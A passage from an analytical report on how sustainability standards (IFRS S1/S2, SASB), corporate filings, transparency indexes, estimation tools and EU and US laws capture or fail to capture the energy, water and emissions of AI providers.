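The company also reports how much of its business is vulnerable to physical risks, such as heatwaves and water shortages, and to transition risks, such as new carbon taxes. It has to explain how these risks affect its finances, now and in future. It can leave out the numbers if these effects are too uncertain or it can't separate them from others, but it must then say why and describe the effects in words. If it has a net emissions target, it must also publish the gross target and say how far it relies on carbon credits.

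S2 also requires scenario analysis, in which the company tests its strategy against several possible futures, such as one where governments tax carbon heavily or one where drought becomes common around its data centres. A company with high exposure and enough resources has to use a more advanced quantitative method, so a large AI provider with much at stake couldn't rely on narrative alone.

However, a company does not have to repeat the analysis until it renews its strategic plan, which might happen every three to five years. A provider whose electricity use grew by 50% a year, the recent rate for AI-focused data centres, would use 3.4 times as much after three years. It would have to update its conclusions about its resilience every year, but could base them on an analysis done when it used less than a third as much electricity.

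### The industry metrics

The requirements described so far apply to every industry. For industry-specific metrics, S1 and S2 refer companies to the Sustainability Accounting Standards Board (SASB) standards, which cover 77 industries. SASB became part of the ISSB in 2022, and companies must "refer to and consider" its standards, according to ESG Today's *ISSB Kicks Off Update of Sector-Focused SASB Sustainability Reporting Standards*. After considering a metric, a company can decide that it doesn't apply.

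No SASB industry is specific to AI. Most providers would use the standard for software and IT services or the one for internet media, and their chip suppliers would use the one for semiconductors:

| Topic | Software and IT services; internet media | Semiconductors |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | Total used; shares from the grid and from renewables | The same |
| Water | Withdrawal and consumption; share of each in areas of high water stress | The same |
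| Data centres | How environmental considerations affect planning | None |
| Emissions | None beyond S2 | Scope 1, with perfluorinated gases shown separately |
| Products | None | Energy efficiency of processors in servers, desktops and laptops; hazardous substances |
| Privacy | Users whose data served a secondary purpose; legal losses; requests from police and other authorities | None |
| Workforce | Employees on work visas; engagement; diversity | Employees on work visas; exposure to health hazards |

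The privacy metrics may cover more of AI than their drafters intended. SASB lists improving a company's products as an example of a secondary purpose, so a provider that trains its next model on customers' chats would probably have to count those customers. It wouldn't have to count people whose work it collected from the internet, just as under GRI's privacy standard.

The workforce metrics cover only employees, so they leave out most data labellers. Neither provider standard has a metric for local air pollution, such as that from on-site gas turbines.

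The data-centre metric is a discussion rather than a number. A provider has to explain how energy and water use affect the location, design and operation of its data centres, including those it rents. An informative answer would help a town considering a planning application, but a provider could also answer with only general statements about efficient cooling.

#### The revision

The ISSB is revising the SASB standards in two phases. According to the ISSB's *Enhancing the SASB Standards*, the first phase began with drafts that rewrite nine standards and make smaller changes to another 41. The board added drafts for three more standards in March 2026. It did not choose the technology sector for a full rewrite, though some of the smaller changes affect technology companies.

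In July 2026 all 12 ISSB members agreed to revise the six technology and communications standards next (ISSB, 2026). In *Priorities for the next phase of SASB enhancements* (2026), the ISSB's staff support this by citing data centres' dependence on natural resources, the effects of AI, and the industry's need for reliable energy, water and critical minerals. Technology is also by far the largest sector in the S&P Global 1200, an index of large companies around the world, making up 38% of its value at the end of April.

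The staff considered two alternatives. The first was to revise how all 77 standards treat a few subjects, such as AI or forced labour. This would have covered companies that use AI, such as banks and hospital groups, as well as those that sell it. But the staff thought it would be hard to get good comments from so many industries at once, and recommended the narrower project partly because it was less likely to run late. The second alternative, a review of every industry's definition and topics, would have left the metrics unchanged.

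The board hasn't yet published a draft, so nobody knows whether it will propose a separate metric for AI. The staff want to finish most of the work before the board's next work plan begins in 2028. If companies then get 12 to 18 months to prepare, as the ISSB (2026) has planned for three of the first-phase standards, the new metrics may not take effect until 2029 or later.

The relationship between the industry metrics and the main standards may also change. *SR News*, published by Singapore's accountancy body, ISCA, reports that in October 2026 the board discussed clarifying it.

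### One provider's report

Suppose that the company from the GRI example, which used 2 TWh of electricity, is listed in a country that requires the IFRS standards. It generates a quarter of its electricity in its own gas turbines, which emit 500 grams per kilowatt-hour. It buys the rest from a grid that emits 400 grams, with certificates for every kilowatt-hour. Its main figures might be:

| Metric | Amount |
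|---|---|
| Scope 1 emissions | 250,000 tonnes |
| Scope 2 emissions, location-based | 600,000 tonnes |
| Scope 3 emissions | 1,500,000 tonnes |
| Total energy used | 9.9 million gigajoules |
| Share from the grid | 55% |
| Share from renewables | 55% |
| Water consumed | 2.4 million cubic metres |
| Share of that in areas of high water stress | 30% |

The energy total is higher than 7.2 million gigajoules, the equivalent of 2 TWh, because SASB counts the energy in the gas rather than the electricity generated from it. Turbines with an efficiency of 40% burn 2.5 units of gas for each unit of electricity. If the company had bought all its electricity from the grid, it would have reported 27% less energy for the same computing.

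A model developer that rents all its servers could report far less still. SASB's energy metric covers only the energy a company consumes directly, so the developer might report little more than the electricity its offices use. The servers' emissions would normally appear in its Scope 3 total, but S2 doesn't require a separate amount for each Scope 3 category. A company has to list the categories it included, but it can report one figure covering rented servers, business flights and its other Scope 3 emissions.

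As under GRI, the figures would be the same whether AI used 10% or 60% of the electricity. But S1 also prohibits companies from hiding material information by combining unlike items. In the standard's own example, a company may have to report water taken from dry areas separately from water taken elsewhere. An investor could similarly argue that if AI is the reason the provider's electricity use is growing, and that growth is a financial risk, combining AI with email and storage hides the risk. For now, each provider decides whether to report AI separately.

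### A large effect on a river, a small one on the accounts

One of the provider's data centres consumes 120,000 cubic metres of water a year in a dry river basin, which is 30% of the 400,000 that a town there can safely draw. At $3 per cubic metre, the water costs $360,000, less than 0.0004% of the company's $100 billion revenue. The site accounts for only 5% of the company's water use, so it hardly affects the total in the table either.

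The data centre's water use becomes financially material if the town can threaten the site. Suppose the data centre cost $2 billion and there is a 10% chance that the town will withdraw its permit. The expected loss is $200 million, which an investor might well want to know about. The company would describe the threat to its building, the revenue it could lose and its plans for dry cooling, but it would have no particular reason to describe the effect on the town's wells.

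The company could also remove the risk without saving any water. If it signed a 20-year contract that guaranteed its supply even in a drought, the town would be worse off, but the company would have less to report. A town too poor or weak to refuse a permit poses little financial risk, so the people most exposed to the damage may be the least likely to appear in the report.

The share of water from stressed areas gives some warning, but a company can report one figure for all those areas combined, as it can under GRI. The measure also relies on maps of past water stress, so a new data centre could use up much of a basin's spare water before the basin's rating changed.

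In October 2026, the ISSB published draft guidance about nature, including how a company's impacts can turn into financial risks. ISCA has invited comments on the draft. It is a practice statement, which companies normally don't have to follow, and it keeps the focus on information for investors.

### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is a recent test of what investors learn when a company reports financial risks without following S2. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, filed the form in the United States on 26 October. A company must publish this document before it sells shares to the public. The cover classifies Anthropic under code 7372, prepackaged software, which also covers firms that sell accounting programs.

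Anthropic's computing commitments are large enough for energy to matter to investors. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that an amended filing gives commitments of $895.4 billion and third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion, which puts the commitments at about 13 years of revenue at that quarter's rate. Yet *The Climate Question Hanging Over Anthropic's IPO* (Worland, 2026) found that the company was relying on gas for its upcoming data centres and said little about the effect on the climate.

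Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, objects that the filing says little about the risks to everyone else, and calls for a second prospectus to cover them. This is in effect an argument for impact materiality. The criticism of the rules is fair, but a prospectus exists to inform potential investors. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it has to balance shareholders' interests against those of the people it affects, but that legal form doesn't by itself require it to publish figures for its emissions or water use.

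Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic labeled 'high risk' as investors' concerns rise pre-IPO*, reports that some investors have flagged ESG risks in Anthropic's business model and finances.

S2 would add emissions in tonnes, a scenario analysis and an estimate of how much of the business is exposed to climate risks. The emissions may not look important beside the accounts, however. If a provider with Anthropic's revenue ran one gigawatt of computing on gas power all year, at 500 grams per kilowatt-hour, it would emit about 4.4 million tonnes. A carbon tax of $50 a tonne would cost $219 million, or about 0.3% of revenue at the third-quarter rate.

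Renting data centers makes a company's emissions disclosures harder to interpret. Climate Power's *Anthropic Is Now a Worse-Polluting Data Center Company Than Elon Musk* (2026) links Anthropic to a gas-powered complex near Memphis and puts its payments to the owner, SpaceX, at $1.25 billion a month. Climate Power is a campaign group and its ranking comes from its own tracker, so other methods might give a different order. But the arrangement it describes would raise an accounting question under S2, because the emissions from the electricity could fall under Anthropic's Scope 2 or be hard to identify within its Scope 3 total, depending on the lease.

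Anthropic makes a similar distinction in its public commitments on electricity prices and water-efficient cooling. It makes them directly for data centres it develops with partners, but for capacity it leases in existing data centres, it is only "exploring further ways" to address its effect on prices. The commitments appear on Anthropic's website, but in an IFRS report the company would have to give the base year, milestones and progress for any climate target among them.

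### Where companies have to use the standards

Close to 50 countries have taken steps towards adopting the standards, according to TriplePundit's *Support for Global Sustainability Reporting Standards is Growing* (2026). Asia Pacific leads, according to research by the accountancy body ACCA that Umesh (2026), in *Asia Pacific leads adoption of sustainability reporting standards, finds ACCA*, describes. Many countries have changed the standards or the timetable:

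| Jurisdiction | Approach |
|---|---|
| Chile, Malaysia, Nigeria | Standards unchanged |
| Mexico | Standards unchanged, with compulsory outside assurance |
| Australia | References to industry-specific climate metrics removed |
| Jordan | Climate reporting compulsory from the 2026 financial year, the rest optional |
| United Kingdom | Listed companies comply or explain: Scopes 1 and 2 from 2028, Scope 3 from 2029, other topics from 2030 |
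| Brazil | Compulsory reporting replaced by "comply or explain" in June 2026 |
| China | Double materiality instead of financial materiality alone |
| United States | Not adopted |

TriplePundit also lists Singapore among the countries that left the standards unchanged, although ISCA was still collecting comments on Singapore's draft climate standards in July 2026.

Because of the changes, an Australian AI provider has no obligation to consider SASB's water and data-centre metrics, and companies in Jordan can leave privacy and the workforce out of their reports. A Chinese provider, by contrast, may have to consider its effect on a river as well as the river's effect on its profits.

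The largest gap in the standards' coverage is the United States. According to the ISSB staff, 20 companies make up 74% of the technology sector's value in the S&P Global 1200, and 16 of them are American. Most of the industry's biggest companies are therefore not required in their home country to use the technology standards the board is rewriting.

The standards can still affect those companies through their customers. A British or Malaysian bank that reports Scope 3 emissions must prioritise specific, recent and verified data where it can get them without undue cost. The bank can't force an American provider to supply such data, but many customers asking for the same figure may have more influence than one.

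### Building on them, or around them

The best reason to build on the IFRS standards is that governments are writing them into law. A company can ignore SCI for AI without penalty, but a listed company has to follow its stock exchange's rules. The figures also appear alongside the financial statements, so the finance department has to take responsibility for them. S1 allows companies less secrecy than GRI does, because they can withhold commercially sensitive information about opportunities but not about risks. A provider that considered its electricity supply a material risk couldn't omit it as confidential.

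Comparability and assurance are weaker arguments for the IFRS standards than supporters often suggest. The ISSB's *Basis for Conclusions on IFRS S2 Climate-related Disclosures* reports that investors asked for information that was more "consistent, complete, comparable and verifiable". But S2 doesn't prescribe emission factors, and the ISSB leaves each country to decide whether to require assurance. *Onset of Mandatory Sustainability Requirements Begins to Impact Global Reporting* (O'Bannon, 2026) describes a survey by accountancy bodies which found that companies around the world still use a mix of standards.

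The ISSB has also relaxed some requirements. Companies can leave out Scope 3 in their first year. When they report emissions from their financial activities, amendments from December 2025 let them count only those from loans and investments, and exclude derivatives. Australia's accounting standards board, the AASB, says equivalent changes take effect there in January 2027. For AI, the changes mainly affect the banks that help fund data centres. A bank that lends for a data centre still has to count a share of the data centre's emissions, but a bank that only helps the owner sell shares can leave them out.

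None of these reliefs stops the ISSB from adding a metric for AI to the software standard. The metric could cover the electricity that accelerators use in owned and rented data centres, with training and inference shown separately. Providers already meter much of this, and investors could use it to judge how exposed a company is to power prices. Investors will have an opportunity to ask for the metric when the draft technology standards come out.

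The lack of an impact view is harder to fix, because it follows from the purpose of the standards. A metric for each data centre's share of the local water supply would help the town, but the ISSB could justify it only by showing that investors need it. Where residents can block a project, investors probably do need it. Elsewhere, a town would need a GRI report, or a law that requires disclosure whether or not investors need it.

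## What providers disclose, and what the law requires

Every method of measuring AI's footprint needs figures that only the provider has, such as the electricity a model uses, the number of tokens it serves and the location of its machines. L.1801, SCI for AI and the GHG Protocol describe how to use these figures, but they can't force a company to disclose them.

### How much is public

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 AI developers on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose. Two researchers scored each answer independently, and the companies could then contest the scores. The environmental questions cover the energy and water used, and the carbon emitted, in the final training run of each company's flagship model.

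Ten of the 13 providers disclosed none of this: AI21 Labs, Alibaba, Amazon, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI. The exceptions were IBM, Meta and the business software company Writer. Meta was the only large American technology company with billions of users to disclose anything, and it disclosed only its emissions.

Some of the ten companies have published environmental data that didn't earn them a point. Google's figure for a Gemini prompt covers inference, and Mistral's life cycle assessment covers a different model from the one in the index. The scoring was otherwise generous, since a company without a figure could generally get the point by saying so and naming the supplier that had it.

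No company gave detailed statistics on how much people used its flagship model, so the divisor for sharing out training emissions is still missing.

The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025. Some of the fall is probably due to a harder test, since the researchers added 55 new questions and tightened others. But some companies also became more secretive. In 2024, AI21 Labs reported using 570 to 760 megawatt-hours of electricity, which was much more useful than its emissions estimate of 2 to 300 tonnes. In 2025 it reported neither figure.

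The index also covers how developers pay data workers, where the workers live and what protections they have. IBM earned all 34 points in the part on data, labour and computing. Mistral and Midjourney earned none, and OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI earned at most three each.

*Misinformation by Omission* (Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues, 2025) sorted 754 notable models released between 2010 and early 2025 into three groups. Developers of models in the first group reported energy use or emissions directly. Developers in the second released enough information, such as the computing used for training, for others to make an estimate. Developers in the third did neither.

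No developer reported directly before 2019. Direct reporting peaked at 10% of the models released in 2022, then fell sharply as more models became commercial products. By the first quarter of 2025, most new models were again in the third group.

Heavily used models are even less transparent. Luccioni and colleagues examined the 20 most popular models in May 2025 on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models. Models with no disclosure accounted for 84% of the tokens, those with indirect disclosure for 14%, and the one model with direct disclosure, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, for 2%. OpenRouter doesn't count people who use ChatGPT or Gemini through the companies' own apps, so the share of all AI use that involved models with no disclosure was probably above 84%.

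### How a guess became a fact

When providers don't publish figures, other people's guesses spread. The best-known example is the claim that a ChatGPT query uses 3 watt-hours, ten times as much as a Google search. Luccioni and colleagues traced it back through three steps:

1. In 2009, Google wrote that an average search used 0.3 watt-hours.
2. In 2023, John Hennessy, the chairman of Google's parent company, told Reuters that an exchange with a language model probably cost ten times as much as a standard search.
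3. Later that year, a researcher multiplied the two and published an estimate of about 3 watt-hours.

Hennessy had no connection with OpenAI and was comparing the cost of AI with that of searches in 2023, not 2009. The resulting estimate is about nine times the 0.34 watt-hours that Sam Altman later gave for a ChatGPT query.

The researchers then read 100 news articles about ChatGPT's energy use. Of these, 53 repeated the 3 watt-hour figure or the comparison with a search, and another 22 gave a different precise figure. Only five called for caution or more transparency.

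Another well-known claim is that training an AI model emits as much as five cars do over their lifetimes. It comes from a 2019 estimate by Strubell's team of 284 tonnes for a neural architecture search, which was far more than ordinary training emitted at the time. But training Meta's Llama 3.1 models emitted 40 times that estimate, so the claim is probably too low for today's largest models.

Some unsupported figures favour the industry. Boston Consulting Group wrote in 2021 that AI could cut global emissions by 5 to 10% by 2030, and repeated the estimate in a report that Google commissioned. Neither report shows how the firm extrapolated from individual projects to global emissions.

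### Why providers keep their figures private

Energy per token can reveal what a service costs to run. Suppose a provider announces that generating a million output tokens uses 1 kilowatt-hour of computing energy. A rival that knows which chip the provider uses, and that each chip and its share of the server draw 1.2 kilowatts, can work out that a chip generates 1.2 million tokens an hour. If the chip rents for $3 an hour, a million tokens cost the provider about $2.50. A customer paying $15 would have a good argument for a discount, and the rival would know how efficient the provider's software was.

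Wan and colleagues suggest that developers may disclose little about their computing because they see it as a competitive advantage, though companies rarely give this reason themselves. Of those that declined to take part in the index, one said it wasn't an AI developer and another said its team was too busy. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's Gemini team all refused to give one group of journalists useful energy figures, according to the programmer Simon Willison's weblog. The journalists measured Meta's open models instead, and found that the largest used 6,706 joules, or about 1.9 watt-hours, for a response.

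Luccioni and colleagues reply that other competitive industries are open, citing ingredient labels on food. The comparison isn't quite fair, since a supermarket can't work out a manufacturer's profit from a list of ingredients. A rating in broad classes would be closer to a food label and would reveal much less than a figure per token.

IBM and Writer show that a developer can disclose a great deal and stay in business. IBM has published that its Granite 3 8B model cost about $10 million to build. But both companies sell mainly to other businesses, which want to know what they are buying. The developers whose models probably used the most computing disclose the least about it, and they may have more to lose from disclosure.

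A stronger argument against secrecy is that it can hurt the providers themselves. According to Oviedo and colleagues, some outside estimates were 4 to 20 times too high. Efficient providers therefore have a reason to correct such estimates by publishing low, well-documented figures, but a provider whose models use more than people assume is better off saying nothing. Even an efficient provider may not want to publish a fast-growing total.

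### Estimating closed models from open ones

Anyone with the right hardware can measure an open model, but most people use closed ones. In September 2026, Sustainable AI Group released CLEER, short for Closed-model Latent Energy Estimation Range, which uses measurements of open models to estimate the energy use of closed ones:

1. The group ran over 20 open models, with 20 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, on various hardware. It also varied how many requests ran together. The 2,400 test runs covered more than 425 million tokens.
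2. It matched each closed model to the open models that performed most like it.
3. It used the power measurements for those open models to estimate the closed model's energy per token.
4. It expressed the result as a range, since nobody outside the provider knows the real hardware and settings.

The method is a clear improvement on assuming one server and eight requests, as Jegham and colleagues did, but it still depends on the match in the second step. If a provider runs its model on half the electricity at the same speed, the closest open model won't reflect that saving.

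Google's models run on Google's own chips, which outsiders can't measure. For these models, CLEER starts from the figure Google published for its accelerators and adjusts it for each model's performance. Its Gemini estimates therefore aren't an independent check on Google.

For the same task, CLEER's estimates of energy use varied more than 30-fold depending on the model. This figure measures the difference between models, not the uncertainty in each model's estimate. Suppose the range for one model is 0.2 to 0.8 watt-hours and for another 0.5 to 2. The second probably uses more, but a customer couldn't be sure because the ranges overlap. Several conclusions depend only on comparisons, and Heatmap News' *Which AI Models Use the Most Energy?* (2026) also presents the tool as a guide to relative energy intensity.

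Converting energy into carbon adds more uncertainty. The Sustainable AI Group dashboard assumes by default that on-site gas turbines supply the power and emit 640 grams per kilowatt-hour, and that the data centre's PUE is 1.45. With the US grid average of 341 grams and Google's PUE of 1.09, emissions from the same computing would be 60% lower. Users can change both settings, but most won't know the right values.

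Two other findings are useful to customers. A typical agent session used 27 times as much energy as a typical chat with the same model. In about one in five comparisons, the cheaper model used more energy, so a carbon estimate based on spending could wrongly favour it.

CLEER also found no meaningful relationship between a model's release date and its energy use, whereas the IEA found that energy per task has been falling at least tenfold a year. These findings can both be true if developers use each gain in efficiency to build a more capable model, so that matching last year's abilities takes less energy while the newest models use as much as before.

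The group calls CLEER a stopgap and says that trustworthy figures from a provider would replace its estimates. The ITU also wants to move from estimates to measurement. The first report in its series *Measuring what matters* criticised the reliance on indirect estimates, and the second, *Measuring what matters* (2026), presents tools from a hackathon meant to replace them. One prototype uses sensors to track electricity and water use during AI work. Another shows employees the footprint of each query and helps them write prompts that need less computing.

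These tools work best for an organisation that runs its own machines, because a customer can't put a sensor in a provider's data centre. One of them, a calculator for training, relies on the chip's rated power, which is an indirect estimate. The report also proposes energy per parameter as a measure of efficiency. By that measure, a model with twice the parameters that uses 50% more energy would rate as more efficient than the smaller one, even if both gave the same answers.

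### Five laws, and who sees the figures

Governments can demand what researchers can only ask for. Five laws and rules matter most:

| Rule | Who reports | What they report | Who receives it | Is it public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 53 and Annex XI | Developers of general-purpose models offered in the EU | The model's energy consumption, known or estimated | The EU's AI Office and national authorities, on request | No |
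| EU Energy Efficiency Directive | Data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment | Energy, water, waste heat and renewable power | An EU database, sometimes through a national one | Only as totals for countries and the EU |
| EU Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive (CSRD) | Companies with over 1,000 employees and €450 million in turnover | Emissions, energy, water, workers and other material topics | Readers of the annual report | Yes |
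| California's SB 253 | Companies with over $1 billion in revenue that do business in the state | Scope 1 and 2 emissions, with Scope 3 from 2027 | The state | Yes |
| US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) climate rule | Larger listed companies | Scope 1 and 2 emissions, if material | The SEC and investors | It never took effect |

#### The AI Act

Of the five, only the AI Act requires information about individual models. A developer must keep technical documentation that includes the computing used for training and the model's energy consumption. If the energy consumption isn't known, the developer can estimate it from the computing used. Open models are exempt unless they are powerful enough to count as a systemic risk under the Act.

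The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026. But the documentation goes to regulators, who must protect trade secrets. The Act also requires developers to give information to companies that build products on their models, but this information doesn't have to include energy use, so it doesn't help a customer fill in its Scope 3 accounts.

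Wan and colleagues point out that the Act requires little public disclosure from developers beyond a summary of each model's training data. A code of practice, which companies can sign to show how they will comply, encourages them to consider publishing more. Seven of the 13 companies in the index had signed it in full, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI. These five were among the ten companies with no environmental disclosures, though the code was too new to have affected their scores much.

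The Act lets the Commission specify how developers must measure and calculate energy consumption, so that the results are comparable and verifiable. The Commission could then make a method such as L.1801 compulsory for these files, and regulators could at least compare the models.

#### Data centres and companies

The Energy Efficiency Directive has required data centres to report every year since 2024. The data are more detailed than anything in a company's annual report, with a PUE and a water figure for each site. However, the 2024 regulation that set up the database treats the figures for individual sites as confidential, so a town can look up its country's total but not the figures for the data centre beside it. Operators also don't have to report AI separately from other computing.

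The CSRD could give the public more information, because it applies double materiality and covers supply-chain workers as well as emissions, energy and water. But the EU has cut it back. In 2025 it delayed reporting by two years for most companies that hadn't yet started. A further directive in early 2026 narrowed the scope to companies with both more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in turnover, for financial years from 2027. EFRAG, which drafts the reporting standards, has also proposed cutting the number of compulsory data points by 61%.

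The employee threshold suits AI badly. A factory that uses a lot of electricity usually employs a lot of people, but a model developer with 900 employees can use as much electricity as a city. If that developer is European, it doesn't have to report, however high its turnover. Non-European groups with large sales in the EU come under separate rules a year later.

California's law has no employee threshold and covers private companies, so staying private doesn't exempt OpenAI. In February 2026 the California Air Resources Board set 10 August 2026 as the first deadline, for reporting Scope 1 and 2 emissions. Scope 3 emissions will matter more for developers that rent their servers. Companies follow the GHG Protocol, so they can report total emissions without showing AI's share.

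The SEC adopted its climate disclosure rule in March 2024 and suspended it a month later, after companies and states sued. In March 2025 it stopped defending the rule in court. Luccioni and colleagues still listed the rule among existing laws that year. The rule would have revealed little about model developers because it left out Scope 3 emissions and private companies.

#### One training run under all five

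Suppose a developer uses 50 gigawatt-hours to train a model in a rented data centre in Sweden. The developer records this in its AI Act file, which only regulators can see. The data centre reports its electricity for the year to the EU database, and the public sees a total for Sweden. Under the CSRD or California's law, the cloud company includes the emissions in its Scope 2 total and the developer includes them in its Scope 3 total. The companies have accounted for the electricity or its emissions under three of the five rules, and possibly a fourth, but nobody outside the regulators can find the 50 gigawatt-hour figure.

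The EU database would have no record of a model trained in Texas, but the AI Act file would still contain the figure if the developer offered the model in Europe.

### Can existing EU rules make AI sustainable?

Le Goff argues that EU law, as it stood in October 2025, did not adequately address AI's environmental impact. He says the documentation required by the AI Act mainly covers developing models and largely leaves out running them, while the Act's broader environmental provisions rely on voluntary codes. He considers the Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive (CSRD) promising but weakly enforced. He also argues that the rules for data centres apply to individual sites and don't address the combined effect of building so many.

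The first objection is mostly right. Annex XI refers to the energy consumption of "the model", which could include inference. But developers can't know before release how much people will use a model, and on the form that comes with the code of practice, they report energy only for training. For inference, they report the amount of computation used in a benchmark, so regulators can't use the form to find out how much electricity a popular chatbot uses in a year.

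Le Goff is less convincing on enforcement. He says the CSRD imposes no sanctions, but EU accounting law requires each member state to set penalties for companies that break the reporting rules. The penalties vary, and some countries may rarely use them, so weak enforcement is still a fair concern. The 2026 cuts to the CSRD's scope have probably done more damage, because the companies they removed no longer have to report under it.

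He also leaves out the compulsory reporting for data centres. Including it would strengthen his case in one way, because the EU already collects figures for each site but withholds them from the people who live nearby.

He mainly argues that AI companies don't pay for all the environmental harm they cause, and that disclosure alone doesn't change that. This is true of water and minerals, but less so of carbon in Europe, where the EU's emissions trading system caps the total emissions of power stations and makes them pay for each tonne. A new data centre in Germany raises demand for electricity, which raises the price of permits, and other companies have to cut their emissions to stay under the cap. The system works whether or not anyone knows how much energy a model uses per token. It doesn't apply to a data centre in Texas that serves European users.

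A third directive, on due diligence, would require large companies to look for and address environmental and human rights problems at their suppliers. Le Goff thinks it could reach data-centre operators and hardware makers, and it could also cover data-labelling companies. But since the 2026 cuts, it applies only to companies with over 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in turnover, and not until 2029. It would exclude many smaller developers but cover Google and Microsoft because of their European sales.

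So Le Goff's conclusion holds for transparency and for most impacts other than carbon. His recommendations include common metrics for energy, carbon, water and materials, and giving local communities a say in decisions about data centres. The EU could make quicker progress by publishing figures it already collects.

### Promises without penalties

Two international initiatives in 2026 asked for voluntary disclosure. The first, the UN's AI Environmental Transparency Initiative, aims to make companies' figures comparable. António Guterres made his June request for disclosure as part of it. Kaveh Madani, who led the UN study behind the initiative, told companies that it was a chance to correct "wrong perceptions" of AI, according to UN University. Researchers have made the same appeal to self-interest. The launch announcement named no company that had agreed to take part.

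The second is the Antalya AI Pledge, which Türkiye and the ITU launched on 16 November at the COP31 climate conference. According to ITU (2026), the pledge has four parts: cleaner power and infrastructure, responsible design and purchasing, reporting of environmental impacts, and support for using AI against climate change, especially in poorer countries.

COP31's *Antalya Artificial Intelligence Pledge* is much looser than the ITU's description of it, which says that signatories commit to "measurable actions". The pledge describes its aims as "voluntary and non-prescriptive" and says they "create no new obligations". The part on reporting asks signatories to support assessment, for example through international cooperation and by sharing data in line with national law. A provider could sign and help to fund a workshop on measurement without ever publishing its own energy use. In *Antalya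 AI Pledge Must Turn Climate Ambition into Accountability* (2026), the World Resources Institute, an environmental research group, had already called for more accountability when the text came out in October.

The pledge had 90 endorsements at its launch, according to *COP31 AI pledge draws little support from US tech giants* (2026). The endorsers included nine countries, of which South Korea was the only large one, as well as companies, think tanks and campaign groups. A Turkish minister instead counted 80 declarations of support and 271 specific commitments, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Antalya Yapay Zeka Taahhüdü'ne 80 destek beyanı, 271 somut taahhüt* (2026).

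Alibaba was the only large technology company to sign the pledge. It was also one of the ten developers with no environmental disclosures in the transparency index, so its next model will be an early test of whether the pledge changes anything. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia didn't respond to questions about the pledge. Amazon declined to comment on it but announced its own target of cutting the carbon intensity of its electricity by 65% between 2019 and 2030. Amazon could meet that target and still increase its total emissions if its electricity use tripled.

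The pledge stays open for signatures until COP32 at the end of 2027, and signatories are due to review their progress every year until 2030. Its most useful part may be an optional annex where governments can tick a box to say they will "progressively request" energy and environmental data from AI providers, and can build this into their purchasing rules. Providers have ignored similar requests from researchers and journalists, but a government can refuse to buy from a company that doesn't answer.
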